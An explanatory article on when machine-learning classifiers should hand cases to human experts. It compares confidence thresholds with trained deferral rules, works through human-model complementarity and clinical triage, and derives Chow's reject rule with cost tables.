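# Deferring to humans when a model is unsure: confidence and entropy triggers compared with trained deferrers

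## What it means for a model to defer

In machine learning, deferral means passing a case from a model to a person, who decides it instead. For example, a clinic can let software grade most of its eye photographs and send the rest to a doctor. Online platforms already moderate user posts this way. A model catches the obviously prohibited posts and passes ambiguous ones to a human moderator, who can apply cultural context and common sense (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, 2026).

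A model that defers needs a way to choose which cases go to a person. The easiest way is to hand over any case where the model's own confidence falls below a set level. The other is to train a separate rule on examples of where people do better than the model. Both start from the numbers a classifier outputs.

### One photograph through a classifier

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar does to the vessels at the back of the eye. Doctors look for it in photographs of the retina and grade each photograph from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most severe form). Grade 3 or above means the patient needs a specialist. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict the doctors' grades from such photographs. For each new photograph, the network gives a probability for each grade.

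A network's last layer usually yields raw scores, one per possible answer, and these can be any positive or negative numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for answer $k$, $K$ is the number of possible answers, and $e$ is about 2.718. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Suppose a photograph gets the scores 2, 1, 1.5, 0 and −1 for grades 1 to 5. Softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly 0.46, 0.17, 0.28, 0.06 and 0.02. The model picks the most probable grade, grade 1, and its confidence is that grade's probability, 0.46. If the clinic has set its threshold at 0.80, this photograph goes to a doctor, while one with a confidence of 0.93 stays with the model.

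The model's confidence depends on the question. If the clinic only wants to know whether the patient needs a specialist, it adds up the probabilities of grades 3, 4 and 5 and gets 0.37. The same scores now give the answer "no specialist", with a confidence of 0.63. Raghu and colleagues used this yes-or-no version of the question, and their simplest rule treated a photograph as more uncertain the closer the sum was to 0.5.

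Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Raghu and colleagues therefore adjusted their network's raw outputs before comparing its error rates with the doctors'.

### Reading a deferral curve

The deferral rate is the share of cases that go to the person, and coverage is the share the model keeps. A designer can start from either end, as *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) sets out: fix the coverage and make the errors on it as few as possible, or fix a tolerable error rate and keep as many cases as it allows. Raising the threshold raises the deferral rate. If one raises it step by step and plots the accuracy of model and person together at each rate, the result is a deferral curve. (Some authors plot error instead, so that their good curves dip where these rise.)

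Take 1,000 invented photographs. The model alone gets 900 right, and a doctor alone would get 920 right.

| Deferral rate | Coverage | Model's accuracy on cases it keeps | Doctor's accuracy on cases received | Combined accuracy | Combined accuracy if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90.0% | – | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 93.9% | 80.0% | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 96.3% | 83.5% | 93.7% | 90.4% |
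| 50% | 50% | 98.4% | 87.8% | 93.1% | 91.0% |
| 100% | 0% | – | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

The two ends of the curve are the model alone and the doctor alone. Handing over the 100 photographs on which the model is least confident removes 45 of the model's errors and adds 20 of the doctor's, for 25 fewer errors overall. Of the deferral rates in the table, 20% gives the highest accuracy, above that of either the model or the doctor alone. By 50%, the doctor has taken over many photographs that the model had right, and the combined accuracy has started to fall. Random deferral gives a straight line between the two ends, so the curve's height above that line shows the gain from choosing which cases to defer.

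The third column keeps rising while the combined figure turns down. Some studies report only the third column, so their results would not show such a decline. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared deferral methods on retinal photographs for glaucoma, another eye disease, and scored each method by the model's accuracy on the photographs it kept. That score measures how well a method finds the photographs the model is likely to get wrong, but not whether a doctor would get them right.

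Deferring when confidence is low can reduce combined accuracy even when confidence helps predict errors. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small language model answered 1,218 test prompts and passed those with the lowest confidence to a larger language model rather than to a person. The error rate was 2.6% among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, against 7.3% for all answers, so confidence did help identify errors. Combined accuracy rose from 0.927 with no deferral to 0.934 at a deferral rate of 10%, or about eight more correct answers, but fell to 0.877 at a rate of 50%. The larger model scored only 0.875 on its own. Deferring a random half of the prompts would have given about 0.90, the midpoint of the two models' accuracies, so the confidence rule did worse than random deferral at that rate.

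The best possible curve, or ideal curve, would require knowing in advance which answers were wrong. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) uses it to summarise a rule's whole curve as one number, the fraction of the area between the random line and the ideal curve that the rule captures. The paper studies a small model passing cases to a large one and assumes that the large model is right whenever the small one is, so a handover can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. A doctor, however, can get a case wrong that the model got right, which is why the invented curve bends back down.

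### Four arrangements that resemble deferral

A model that abstains gives no answer, and the method does not account for anyone else giving one. The idea goes back to work by Chow in 1957. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the phrase "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* to distinguish it from learning to abstain. The two training objectives differ in one term, the penalty for each case the model turns away. This penalty is fixed for abstention, but for deferral it is the next decision-maker's loss on that case. They prove that the two objectives are equivalent when the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for a doctor who is never wrong. The survey *AI, Meet Human* by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) puts both methods under the heading "Learn to Abstain", so a paper on abstention may or may not involve a person who decides the cases the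 model turns away.

**Combination.** The model and the person both judge every case, and a formula merges their answers. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a search for supernovae that merged volunteers' classifications of images with a neural network's. The person saves no time, but the team can pool what each party knows, which deferral cannot do. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this limit of deferral with a toy task that has four classes and two yes-or-no features. The model sees one feature and the person sees the other, so neither can always identify the class alone. Even an ideal deferral rule, one that picks the correct party whenever either is correct, fails on cases where both are wrong, which only someone who saw both features could get right.

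In deferral, exactly one party, the model or a person, decides each case. In assistance, which is closely related, the person decides every case after looking at the model's output, as a radiologist might. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), the person also decides every case, and a learned policy controls only what information they see.

**Clarification.** A system can also ask a question and then carry on with the case itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that plan and act through software tools, distinguishes clarification from deferral by who handles the case afterwards. For example, a coding agent with vague instructions asks which behaviour the user wants, then writes the code itself. Asking helps when the request is ambiguous, but it wastes the user's attention when the agent lacks a fact that the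 user doesn't have either. The equivalent in the clinic would be software that requests a sharper photograph and then grades it.

In a model cascade, a small model answers the queries it can and passes the rest to a stronger model, usually to save compute. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, the small model uses a fifth as much compute as the large one, so a cascade that passes on every query uses 1.2 times as much as running the large model alone.

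Deferring to a larger model, as in a cascade, is mathematically almost the same as deferring to a person. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that their objective for a two-model cascade is a special case of an earlier one for deferring to an expert. Results on cascades therefore bear on deferral to people, but they need to be applied with some care. An engineer can run the large model on every training case to see where it fails, which is rarely affordable with a doctor. The large model is also usually better than the small one on almost all cases, while a doctor may not be better than the model that defers to them.

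### Triggers and trained deferrers

A trigger is a rule that defers when a signal from the model crosses a threshold. The signal may be confidence or a related measure such as entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. A trigger works on a model that is already trained and needs no record of what the person would have decided. Changing the threshold immediately changes the deferral rate. However, a trigger uses no information about the person, so at the same threshold it would send the same photographs to a retina specialist and to a first-year medical student.

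A trained deferrer learns when to hand a case to a person by training on cases with that person's recorded answers. Many versions add "defer" to the classifier's possible answers and train it to classify and defer together. Others leave the finished model unchanged and fit a small rule afterwards, called a post-hoc rule. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, favour the post-hoc approach because retraining a large model can cost too much.

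Madras and colleagues use an example from skin cancer to show how extra data on the doctor's record helps. Suppose a model is poor at spotting melanomas that lack pigment. A trigger will tend to pass those cases to the doctor because the model's confidence is low. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them, which requires a rule based partly on the doctor's record. They add that the record need not come from the doctor who will receive the cases, since people tend to share some patterns of error.

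The case for a trained deferral rule may not be decisive. Jitkrittum and colleagues observe that a plain confidence threshold works remarkably well in cascades, often about as well as schemes that modify the model's training, and that the reasons for this had been unclear.

The label "learned deferral" also covers methods that are not trained on a person's answers. Wundram and Baumgartner trained their method with a fixed penalty for deferring and no doctor's decisions in the objective, so it is closer to abstention than the name suggests.

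### Stand-ins for the person

Many experiments on deferring to people replace the person with a second model, as the cascades do, or with a simulated expert. The choice of stand-in can favour one family of rules over the other, so later sections identify the stand-in wherever a result depends on one.

Researchers simulate experts mainly because few large public datasets record several real experts' answers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) reports that most researchers instead take an ordinary dataset and corrupt its correct labels to imitate human error. A common method uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks. The simulated expert is perfect on some categories and guesses at random on the rest. Few people's abilities are so sharply divided, and a rule that learns where the expert is good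 will learn this division more easily than it would learn a real doctor's weak spots.

Another method trains a second classifier to imitate people. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset made for deferral research, avoids this on the grounds that two classifiers trained on similar data may agree with each other more than a classifier and a human would.

Some simulations use data on real human behaviour. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) gave simulated experts on CIFAR-10 the accuracy curves of real annotators, whose performance shifted over a session. Recorded human answers are even closer to real behaviour. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its tests with synthetic experts leave open whether the same problems appear with real annotators, so it repeats the tests on CIFAR-10H, which contains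 labels from 2,571 crowd workers for the CIFAR-10 test images.

The retinal study also uses recorded answers. Its human error rates come from grades that real doctors gave independently, with no model choosing which photographs they saw. Doctors who see only the cases a model is unsure about may grade differently.

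## Complementarity and triage: why divide the work at all

Dividing cases between a model and a person can raise accuracy only if they get different cases wrong. Suppose a model errs on 11% of cases and a person on 10%. If the model also misses every case the person misses, the best possible division still has a 10% error rate, no better than giving the person everything. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1% of cases (0.11 × 0.10), and a perfect division gets the other 99% right. If they never miss the same case, a perfect division makes no errors at all. The model's and the person's individual error rates are the same in all three situations, so a designer can't tell from those rates whether to divide the work.

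Complementarity means that a model and a person together do better than either could alone. Whether it exists is an empirical question, and some of the clearest evidence comes from image classification.

### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and neural networks classify the same difficult pictures. They distorted 1,200 photographs, 75 from each of 16 classes such as bear, oven and bicycle, at four strengths to make 4,800 images. Then 145 people classified 200 images each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, producing 28,997 classifications, at least six per image. The five networks were all small and old by 2026 standards. The researchers retrained each network on distorted images to four different degrees, so that some versions did worse than people and a few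 did better at the heaviest distortions.

On some images, all six people gave low-confidence answers and at most one was right, while at least four of the five networks were right. On others, all six people were confident and correct, while at most one network was correct. These are hand-picked examples, so they show that such images exist but not how common they are.

To measure the overlap across the whole set, Steyvers and colleagues fitted a statistical model of two judges looking at the same image. Each judge, human or machine, has a hidden score for each of the 16 labels. The right label tends to score higher than the wrong ones, and the gap is wider for a better judge. The latent correlation, $\rho$, measures how strongly two judges' scores for the same label rise and fall together, after accounting for which label is right. The model gets a network's scores directly from its output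 probabilities. A person gives only one label and one confidence rating, which the model treats as noisy readings of the person's hidden scores. The researchers gave the model the right labels for some images to estimate these quantities, then used it to infer the labels of other images from the two judges' answers.

For lightly distorted images and moderately retrained networks, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person therefore gets a more independent second opinion from a network than from another person. The pattern held when the researchers reduced the networks' detailed scores to a coarse rating like the one people gave.

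### How far apart the two can be

The theory in the same paper puts a value on that independence. Let $r$ be a judge's skill, meaning the gap between the right label's average score and the wrong labels' average, divided by the spread of the scores. With $L$ possible labels, accuracy is

$$A = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)^{L-1}\,\phi(x-r)\,dx$$

Here $\phi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it up to a given point. The formula adds up, over every value $x$ the right label's score might take, the chance that all the wrong labels score lower. Merging the answers of a human $H$ and a machine $M$ gives a pair with a skill of

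$$r_{HM} = \sqrt{\frac{r_H^2 + r_M^2 - 2\rho\, r_H r_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

if the two judges' scores have the same spread. For judges of equal skill this simplifies to $r\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$. A second judge with a correlation of 0.7 raises skill by 8%, and one with a correlation of 0.4 raises it by 20%. A perfectly correlated second judge adds nothing.

Steyvers and colleagues call a human–machine pair complementary only if it is more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of different networks. They tested this in 320 comparisons covering every distortion strength, degree of retraining and pairing of networks. The human–machine pair met the standard only when the difference in accuracy between the person and the network fell within what they describe as a relatively narrow band.

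The formulas put the band at roughly 63% to 96% network accuracy for a person who is right on 80% of images, with correlations close to those in the data (0.33 between person and network, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between networks). Below that range, the person would gain more from a second person, as was sometimes the case with AlexNet, the weakest network. Above it, the network would gain more from a second network. Lower correlation between person and network widens the band, but some limit remains even at a correlation of zero.

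The result means that pairing a person with a less accurate network can still work better than pairing them with another person. Likewise, people's judgments don't become worthless just because a model is more accurate on average.

### What confidence contributes

The researchers tried three kinds of information for deciding whether to believe the person or the network when they disagree: the network's confidence scores, the person's confidence rating, and an error model that corrects for each one's habitual mistakes on particular classes. The table gives the pair's accuracy with every combination of the three, averaged over the five networks.

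| Information used in merging | Lightest distortion | Second | Third | Heaviest distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 89.5% | 85.8% | 76.9% | 63.6% |
| Error model | 90.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 67.4% |
| Human confidence | 90.3% | 87.6% | 81.5% | 68.6% |
| Machine confidence | 92.5% | 89.5% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| Human confidence and error model | 91.1% | 88.3% | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| Machine and human confidence | 92.7% | 89.9% | 84.1% | 72.2% |
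| Machine confidence and error model | 92.8% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% |
| All three | 93.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 74.8% |

Machine confidence is the most valuable of the three at every distortion strength. Adding it alone gains 3 percentage points at the lightest distortion and 7 at the heaviest. The comparison with human confidence is somewhat uneven because each network scored all 16 labels, while each person gave a single rating on a three-level scale.

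Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021), explain why confidence on the individual case matters so much. With two judges and nothing but their labels, a weighted vote always sides with the judge who has the larger weight, so it can never beat the better of the two. Their own method merges a person's label with a network's probabilities:

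$$P(\text{class } j \mid \text{person chose } i) \propto \varphi_{ij}\, m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the network's probability for class $j$, corrected for overconfidence, and $\varphi_{ij}$ is how often people label an image of class $j$ as $i$. In one example, a person labels a distorted picture of a bear "dog", while the network gives "bear" a corrected probability of 0.78. Combining this with the person's answer gives "bear" a probability of 0.74, so the combined answer is correct even though the person's was wrong.

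On the distorted images, people had an error rate of 9.99% and one of the networks 11.1%, while their merged answers had an error rate of 6.62%. Fitting the method on ten labelled examples was enough to beat both. The gain depends on the network's confidence as well as its accuracy. Kerrigan and colleagues rescaled a network's probabilities to change its confidence without changing its answers. Inflating the confidence moved the merged error rate towards the network's, because the merged answer nearly always matched the network's when the two disagreed, and deflating it moved the rate towards the person's.

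They also replaced the person with a second model and found that merging the two often did no better than the better model alone. They suspect the models' predictions were too similar. If so, experiments that substitute a model for the person may understate what a real person could add.

### From merging to deferring

Both studies combine two judgments on every case and neither tests deferral, but some of their findings still apply to it. Later researchers reused the Steyvers images to compare deferral rules.

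The difference in errors still matters for deferral, because no deferral rule can get a case right if both the person and the model get it wrong. The low correlation between people and networks suggests that such cases are less common than they would be with two people or two networks. Machine confidence is still useful too, because it is available before anyone asks the person, and the table suggests that it helps identify which individual answers to trust.

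The rule cannot use the person's confidence, because it acts before the person has looked at the case. Leaving that confidence out makes the full merging method at most one percentage point worse. Losing the second judgment altogether is more serious. In the bear example, the network's corrected confidence is 0.78, below the threshold of 0.80, so the picture goes to the person, who answers "dog". The network's correct answer is discarded, and nobody learns that the two disagreed.

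The error model still partly holds. A designer can find out beforehand which classes people tend to confuse and use that to decide which cases to hand over. These patterns of confusion are one thing a trained deferrer can learn.

### Triage with a fixed amount of doctors' time

Raghu and colleagues, whose retinal photographs served as the example in the previous section, ask how a clinic should spend a fixed budget of human effort once it has an algorithm. Their answer is triage: the algorithm alone handles some cases, and doctors concentrate on the others. Formally, the clinic picks a set $S$ of cases to automate and a set $T$ to give to doctors, and solves

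$$\min \sum_{x \in S} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} f(x, k_x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in T} k_x \le B$$

The function $g(x)$ is the algorithm's expected error on case $x$. The doctors' expected error, $f(x, k_x)$, depends on the effort $k_x$ they put in, and $B$ is the total effort available. In the experiments, one unit of effort is one doctor's grade for one photograph.

The problem becomes easy if every case in $T$ gets the same effort $k$. Each case then has a triage score, the doctors' loss minus the algorithm's loss:

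$$\tau(x) = f(x, k) - g(x)$$

The clinic automates the cases with the highest scores. Suppose doctors have a 10% chance of misjudging one photograph and the algorithm has a 2% chance. The score is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, which favours the algorithm. On another photograph the chances are 5% and 30%, so the score is −0.25 and the photograph goes to the doctors. With one doctor per case, reversing the score's sign gives the person's relative advantage, which is the person's chance of being right minus the model's. Raghu and colleagues chose how many cases to automate by trying the possible shares and measuring the error at each.

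Errors were counted against a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussing each photograph. Individual doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%. Giving every photograph to the algorithm reduced it to about 4%, and triage reduced it to about 3.5%. The triage figure comes from the best division found, so a clinic that had to choose in advance what share of photographs to automate could have a slightly higher error rate.

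The algorithm made fewer errors on average, but doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of photographs. Deferring those cases explains some of the improvement. The rest comes from the effort that automation frees. If the algorithm grades half the photographs and the budget stays the same, two doctors instead of one can grade each remaining photograph, and the final decision averages their grades. The 3.5% therefore doesn't show what deferral to a single doctor would achieve. A clinic that gave each deferred photograph only one grade to save its doctors' time would lose the benefit of the extra opinions.

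The framework also allows for a clinic that regards an algorithm's mistake as worse than a doctor's. It multiplies the algorithm's losses by a factor $\lambda$ above one. However large the factor, if the clinic can identify photographs on which the algorithm makes no errors, it should automate those, because their loss remains zero.

### A free uncertainty score against trained predictors

Calculating the triage score exactly would require knowing the model's and the human's chances of error on each case. Raghu and colleagues tried two ways to approximate the score.

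The simple approximation is the trigger from the previous section, which doesn't take the doctors into account. It depends only on how close $m(x)$, the network's probability that the patient needs a specialist, is to 0.5. The score is $m(x)(1-m(x))$, which falls from 0.25 when $m(x)$ is 0.5 to 0.0475 when $m(x)$ is 0.05 or 0.95.

The alternative uses two extra networks, both trained on doctors' grades. One predicts whether the main network will disagree with the doctors about a photograph. The other predicts whether the doctors will disagree among themselves, as a sign that the photograph is hard for them. This second network can't flag photographs on which the doctors agree but are wrong. The triage score is the difference between the two predictions. Because the main network is unchanged, this amounts to an early post-hoc rule.

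Dividing the work using the simple score gave better results than either full automation or doctors alone, and using the trained predictors improved them further. Raghu and colleagues also ordered the photographs by each score and counted how many the algorithm could handle before its first mistake. It could handle 35% of all photographs without error using the simple score and 44% using the trained predictors.

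The improvement may come from learning about the doctors, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. The trained version adds an estimate of the doctors' errors and also replaces the easily computed estimate of the algorithm's errors with a learned one. Either change could account for the improvement. The count of error-free photographs is even weaker evidence for the value of learning about the doctors, since it depends only on the algorithm's mistakes.

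The advantage was also less clear on a second set of photographs. This set had no agreed grades, so the researchers used half of each photograph's individual grades as the truth and the other half to represent the doctors. The simpler score found a larger error-free group than the trained predictors did. The researchers traced this to two early mistakes in one of three training runs, which cut the trained predictors' error-free share from 24% to 10%. Allowing for those two mistakes, the methods performed about equally, so the size of the error-free group is a weak basis for choosing between them.

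Both approximations leave much room for improvement. The gains were much larger than with either one when Raghu and colleagues ranked photographs by the true difference between the doctors' and the algorithm's chances of error, which no clinic could know in advance. They conclude that better triage might help more than further small improvements in the algorithm's diagnoses.

### Two meanings of a gain

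The retinal study and the image study both report that people and machines do better together, but they compare the combination with different alternatives. Steyvers and colleagues fix the number of judgments per image at two and ask whether one of them should come from a person. Raghu and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed number of doctors' grades among the photographs. Their mixture has to beat both full automation and doctors grading every photograph with the same total number of grades.

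A deployment could pass one of these tests and fail the other. If a very accurate network is paired with a much weaker person, a second network might be a better partner on the average image, and the pair would then fail the test that Steyvers and colleagues set. Triage could still gain by sending over a small group of cases that the network gets wrong, if the person is reliably right on them. The deferral curve in the previous section uses a third comparison, in which each case gets a single judgment and the person's workload can shrink, so any gain has to come from choosing the right cases to defer.

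### When the model is far ahead

Raghu and colleagues argue that even where an algorithm significantly outperforms people on average, it is best to automate only some of the cases. Their data support this for a gap of about 1.5 percentage points, but some gaps are now far wider. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

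Those averages leave open how much deferral could help. The AI fails on 17% of the hard cases. No deferral rule can improve on 83% if the physicians fail on all of those too, but a perfect rule would reach 100% if they solve them all, which is possible given their 36% average. If the AI's and physicians' errors are unrelated, the ceiling is about 89%. Finding out which is closest would require counting how often physicians solve the cases the AI gets wrong.

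A wide gap in accuracy does make mistaken handovers more harmful. Suppose the AI works through 1,000 of the hard cases, makes 170 errors, and passes the 100 cases it is least sure of to physicians. If the physicians keep to their average, they get 36 of the 100 right. The handover helps only if the AI would have got fewer than 36 right, so at least 65 of its 170 errors must fall within those 100 cases. A good confidence signal might manage this, whereas choosing 100 cases at random would lose about 47 correct diagnoses. But if the cases the AI doubts are also harder than average for physicians, the signal has to be better still. A later section discusses when low confidence is enough.

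The formulas from the image study suggest that merging would also have problems. In a 16-way choice with the correlations used earlier, a person who is right 36% of the time stops being a better partner than a second machine once the machine's accuracy passes about 54%. If the person's scores and the machine's were uncorrelated, that limit would rise to about 90%. These numbers are only a rough guide because diagnosis is not a choice among 16 labels, but they show that the limit depends heavily on a correlation that the headline figures leave out.

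The size of the gap also depends on who is in the comparison. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier round of the Microsoft research. In it, 21 generalists gave 764 diagnoses on 56 cases without search engines or other outside help. They averaged 19.9% accuracy, and the best of them reached 41%. The researchers point out that generalists would in practice refer many such patients to specialists. A hospital deciding whether its AI should defer would need to know the accuracy of the specialist or team who would actually receive the case. It would also need figures for ordinary patients, because the journal's cases are chosen for their difficulty and include no healthy people.

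## The threshold rule and the four premises behind it

The 0.80 threshold in the earlier examples was arbitrary. The best threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with the cost of a person's time. C. K. Chow worked out this relationship in a 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

### Chow's rule

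Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of $c_w$, a right answer incurs none, and handing a case to a person incurs a loss of $c_\ell$, mostly in the person's time. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right, and assume for now that the person is always right.

If the model keeps the case, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_w$. Deferring costs $c_\ell$ whatever the answer turns out to be. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

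$$c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \frac{c_\ell}{c_w} < 1-p \;\Longleftrightarrow\; p < 1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If a handover costs 1 and a mistake costs 4, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. At 70% confidence, keeping the case costs 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 on average, so deferring at a cost of 1 is better. At 80%, keeping it costs 0.8 on average, so the model should answer. At exactly 75%, the two costs are equal. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a clinic needs no prices if it can say that a mistake is as bad as four reviews. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other if the model's confidence equals its true chance of being right.

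The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that the rule is useful only if the penalty for deferring is larger than the penalty for a correct answer and smaller than the penalty for an error. For a yes-or-no question, deferring is never worthwhile if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error, because the model's confidence in its chosen answer is always at least 50%.

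*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a more general form that also lets costs differ from case to case. If a bank pays $5 to review a payment and loses the whole amount when the model makes a mistake, it should review a $20 payment when the model's confidence is below 75% and a $5,000 payment when it is below 99.9%.

If one kind of mistake is worse than another, a yes-or-no question needs two cut-offs. Suppose we assign a loss of 10 to missing a disease, 1 to a needless referral and 0.5 to handing the case to a doctor. Let $d$ be the probability of disease. Answering "healthy" has an expected loss of $10d$, which is below 0.5 only if $d$ is under 5%. Answering "diseased" has an expected loss of $1-d$, which is below 0.5 only if $d$ is over 50%. The model hands every case in between to the doctor. It therefore needs 95% confidence to answer "healthy" but only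 50% to answer "diseased".

### When the person can also be wrong

If the person errs 10% of the time, deferring costs 1 for the handover plus an average of 0.10 × 4 for mistakes, or 1.4 in total. Keeping the case still costs $4(1-p)$ on average. Deferring is cheaper when $1.4 < 4(1-p)$, which means $1-p > 0.35$, or $p < 0.65$. The threshold falls from 75% to 65%, a drop equal to the person's error rate.

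For a person with error rate $e$, the rule becomes

$$p < 1 - e - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves this version for software that reads figures from invoices and bank statements, when the human reviewer misses some errors. The table gives the threshold for several costs and error rates.

| Cost of a mistake, in handovers | Person never wrong | Wrong 5% of the time | Wrong 10% | Wrong 20% |
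|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | 75% | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| 10 | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| 50 | 98% | 93% | 88% | 78% |

As mistakes become more serious, the threshold rises towards the person's own accuracy but never passes it. However serious a mistake is, a person who is right 90% of the time should not take over a case that the model has a 95% chance of getting right. If a mistake is four times as bad as a handover and the question is yes-or-no, the model should hand no cases to a person who is wrong at least 25% of the time.

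Rearranging gives $(1-e) - p > c_\ell/c_w$. The left side is the person's relative advantage, so the rule is to defer when that advantage exceeds the relative cost of a handover. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the same condition for a cascade, with a larger model in the person's place. In their version, the larger model's chance of being right can vary by case, and the best threshold on the first model's confidence then varies too.

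Setting a single threshold therefore requires the person's error rate on the cases the trigger would send them, which can differ greatly from their average over all cases. In the invented set of 1,000 photographs from the first section, the doctor is wrong on 8% overall but on 20% of the 100 photographs where the model is least confident. If one mistake is as bad as four handovers, the threshold is 67% using the 8% error rate and 55% using the 20% error rate.

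### How much a review is worth

Solving the same inequality for the handover cost shows that a review is worth at most $c_w(1-e-p)$. For example, if a mistake costs 4 ($c_w = 4$), the person errs 10% of the time ($e = 0.1$) and the model has a 60% chance of being right ($p = 0.6$), a review is worth at most 1.2.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, calculated break-even costs for whole batches of cases by dividing the saving from avoided mistakes by the number of reviews. Their 15 public datasets covered subjects such as credit card fraud, loan defaults and hospital readmissions, where the outcome of interest is usually rare. The break-even cost rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as they raised the cost of a missed positive case from 5 to 50, with a false alarm costing 1.

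When the researchers added human error, deferral still saved money as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time. They varied this error rate in simulation, and no people took part. The system used sets of plausible answers instead of a plain confidence threshold to decide when to defer, and it deferred 71.9% of cases on average. A rule that deferred only the least certain cases could tolerate a less accurate reviewer, because the model would be wrong more often on those cases.

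A batch of reviews can save money on average even if some of them cost more than they save. Deferring the 100 least certain of the invented photographs removes 25 errors overall. If a mistake costs 4, that saves 100, or 1 per review. Deferring the next 100 removes only 12 more errors and saves 0.48 per review, so the average over all 200 is 0.74. If a review costs 0.60, deferring all 200 saves more than it costs, but the clinic would do better to stop at 100.

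Reviewer accuracy matters in the opposite comparison too, where the starting point is that people review everything. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives a formula for the change in value from automating some of a company's fraud checks. Setting that change to zero gives the break-even cost of one review:

$$c^* = \frac{\eta V_{FA} - (1-\eta)V_{FB} + \gamma V_{LB}}{N-H}$$

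Here $N$ is the number of transactions, $H$ is the number that people still review, and $\eta$ is the share of fraud that reviewers catch. $V_{FA}$ is the value of the fraud the system approves, and $V_{FB}$ is the value of the fraud it blocks. $V_{LB}$ is the value of the legitimate payments it blocks, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of that value lost as a result. Automation pays if a review costs more than $c^*$.

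Suppose a system handles 8,000 of 10,000 transactions alone. It blocks $30,000 of fraud, approves another $20,000 and loses $2,000 by blocking honest customers. If reviewers catch 90% of fraud, automation saves money once a review costs more than about $2.13. If they catch 60%, the break-even cost is $0.25, because they would miss much of the fraud that the system blocks.

### Cost thresholds and budget thresholds

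A cost threshold comes from Chow's formula. A budget threshold depends on how much time the person has, so the system defers the least confident $k$% of cases, whatever their confidence. Chow's formula requires the confidence scores to be true probabilities, but for a budget they only have to rank the cases correctly.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three goals: the lowest total penalty for errors and rejections, the highest coverage for a given error rate, and the lowest error rate for a given coverage. For all three, the best rule is to turn a case away if its expected loss is above a cut-off, and only the cut-off changes. Any score that ranks cases in the same order as their expected loss is enough to build the rule.

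To set a cost threshold, a designer needs held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in training. With a threshold of 75%, the model should be right on about 75% of the held-out cases where its confidence is close to 75%. If it isn't, the designer corrects the confidences before applying the formula. The accuracy of confidences far from the threshold matters less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a rule with an 80% threshold makes the same decision whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

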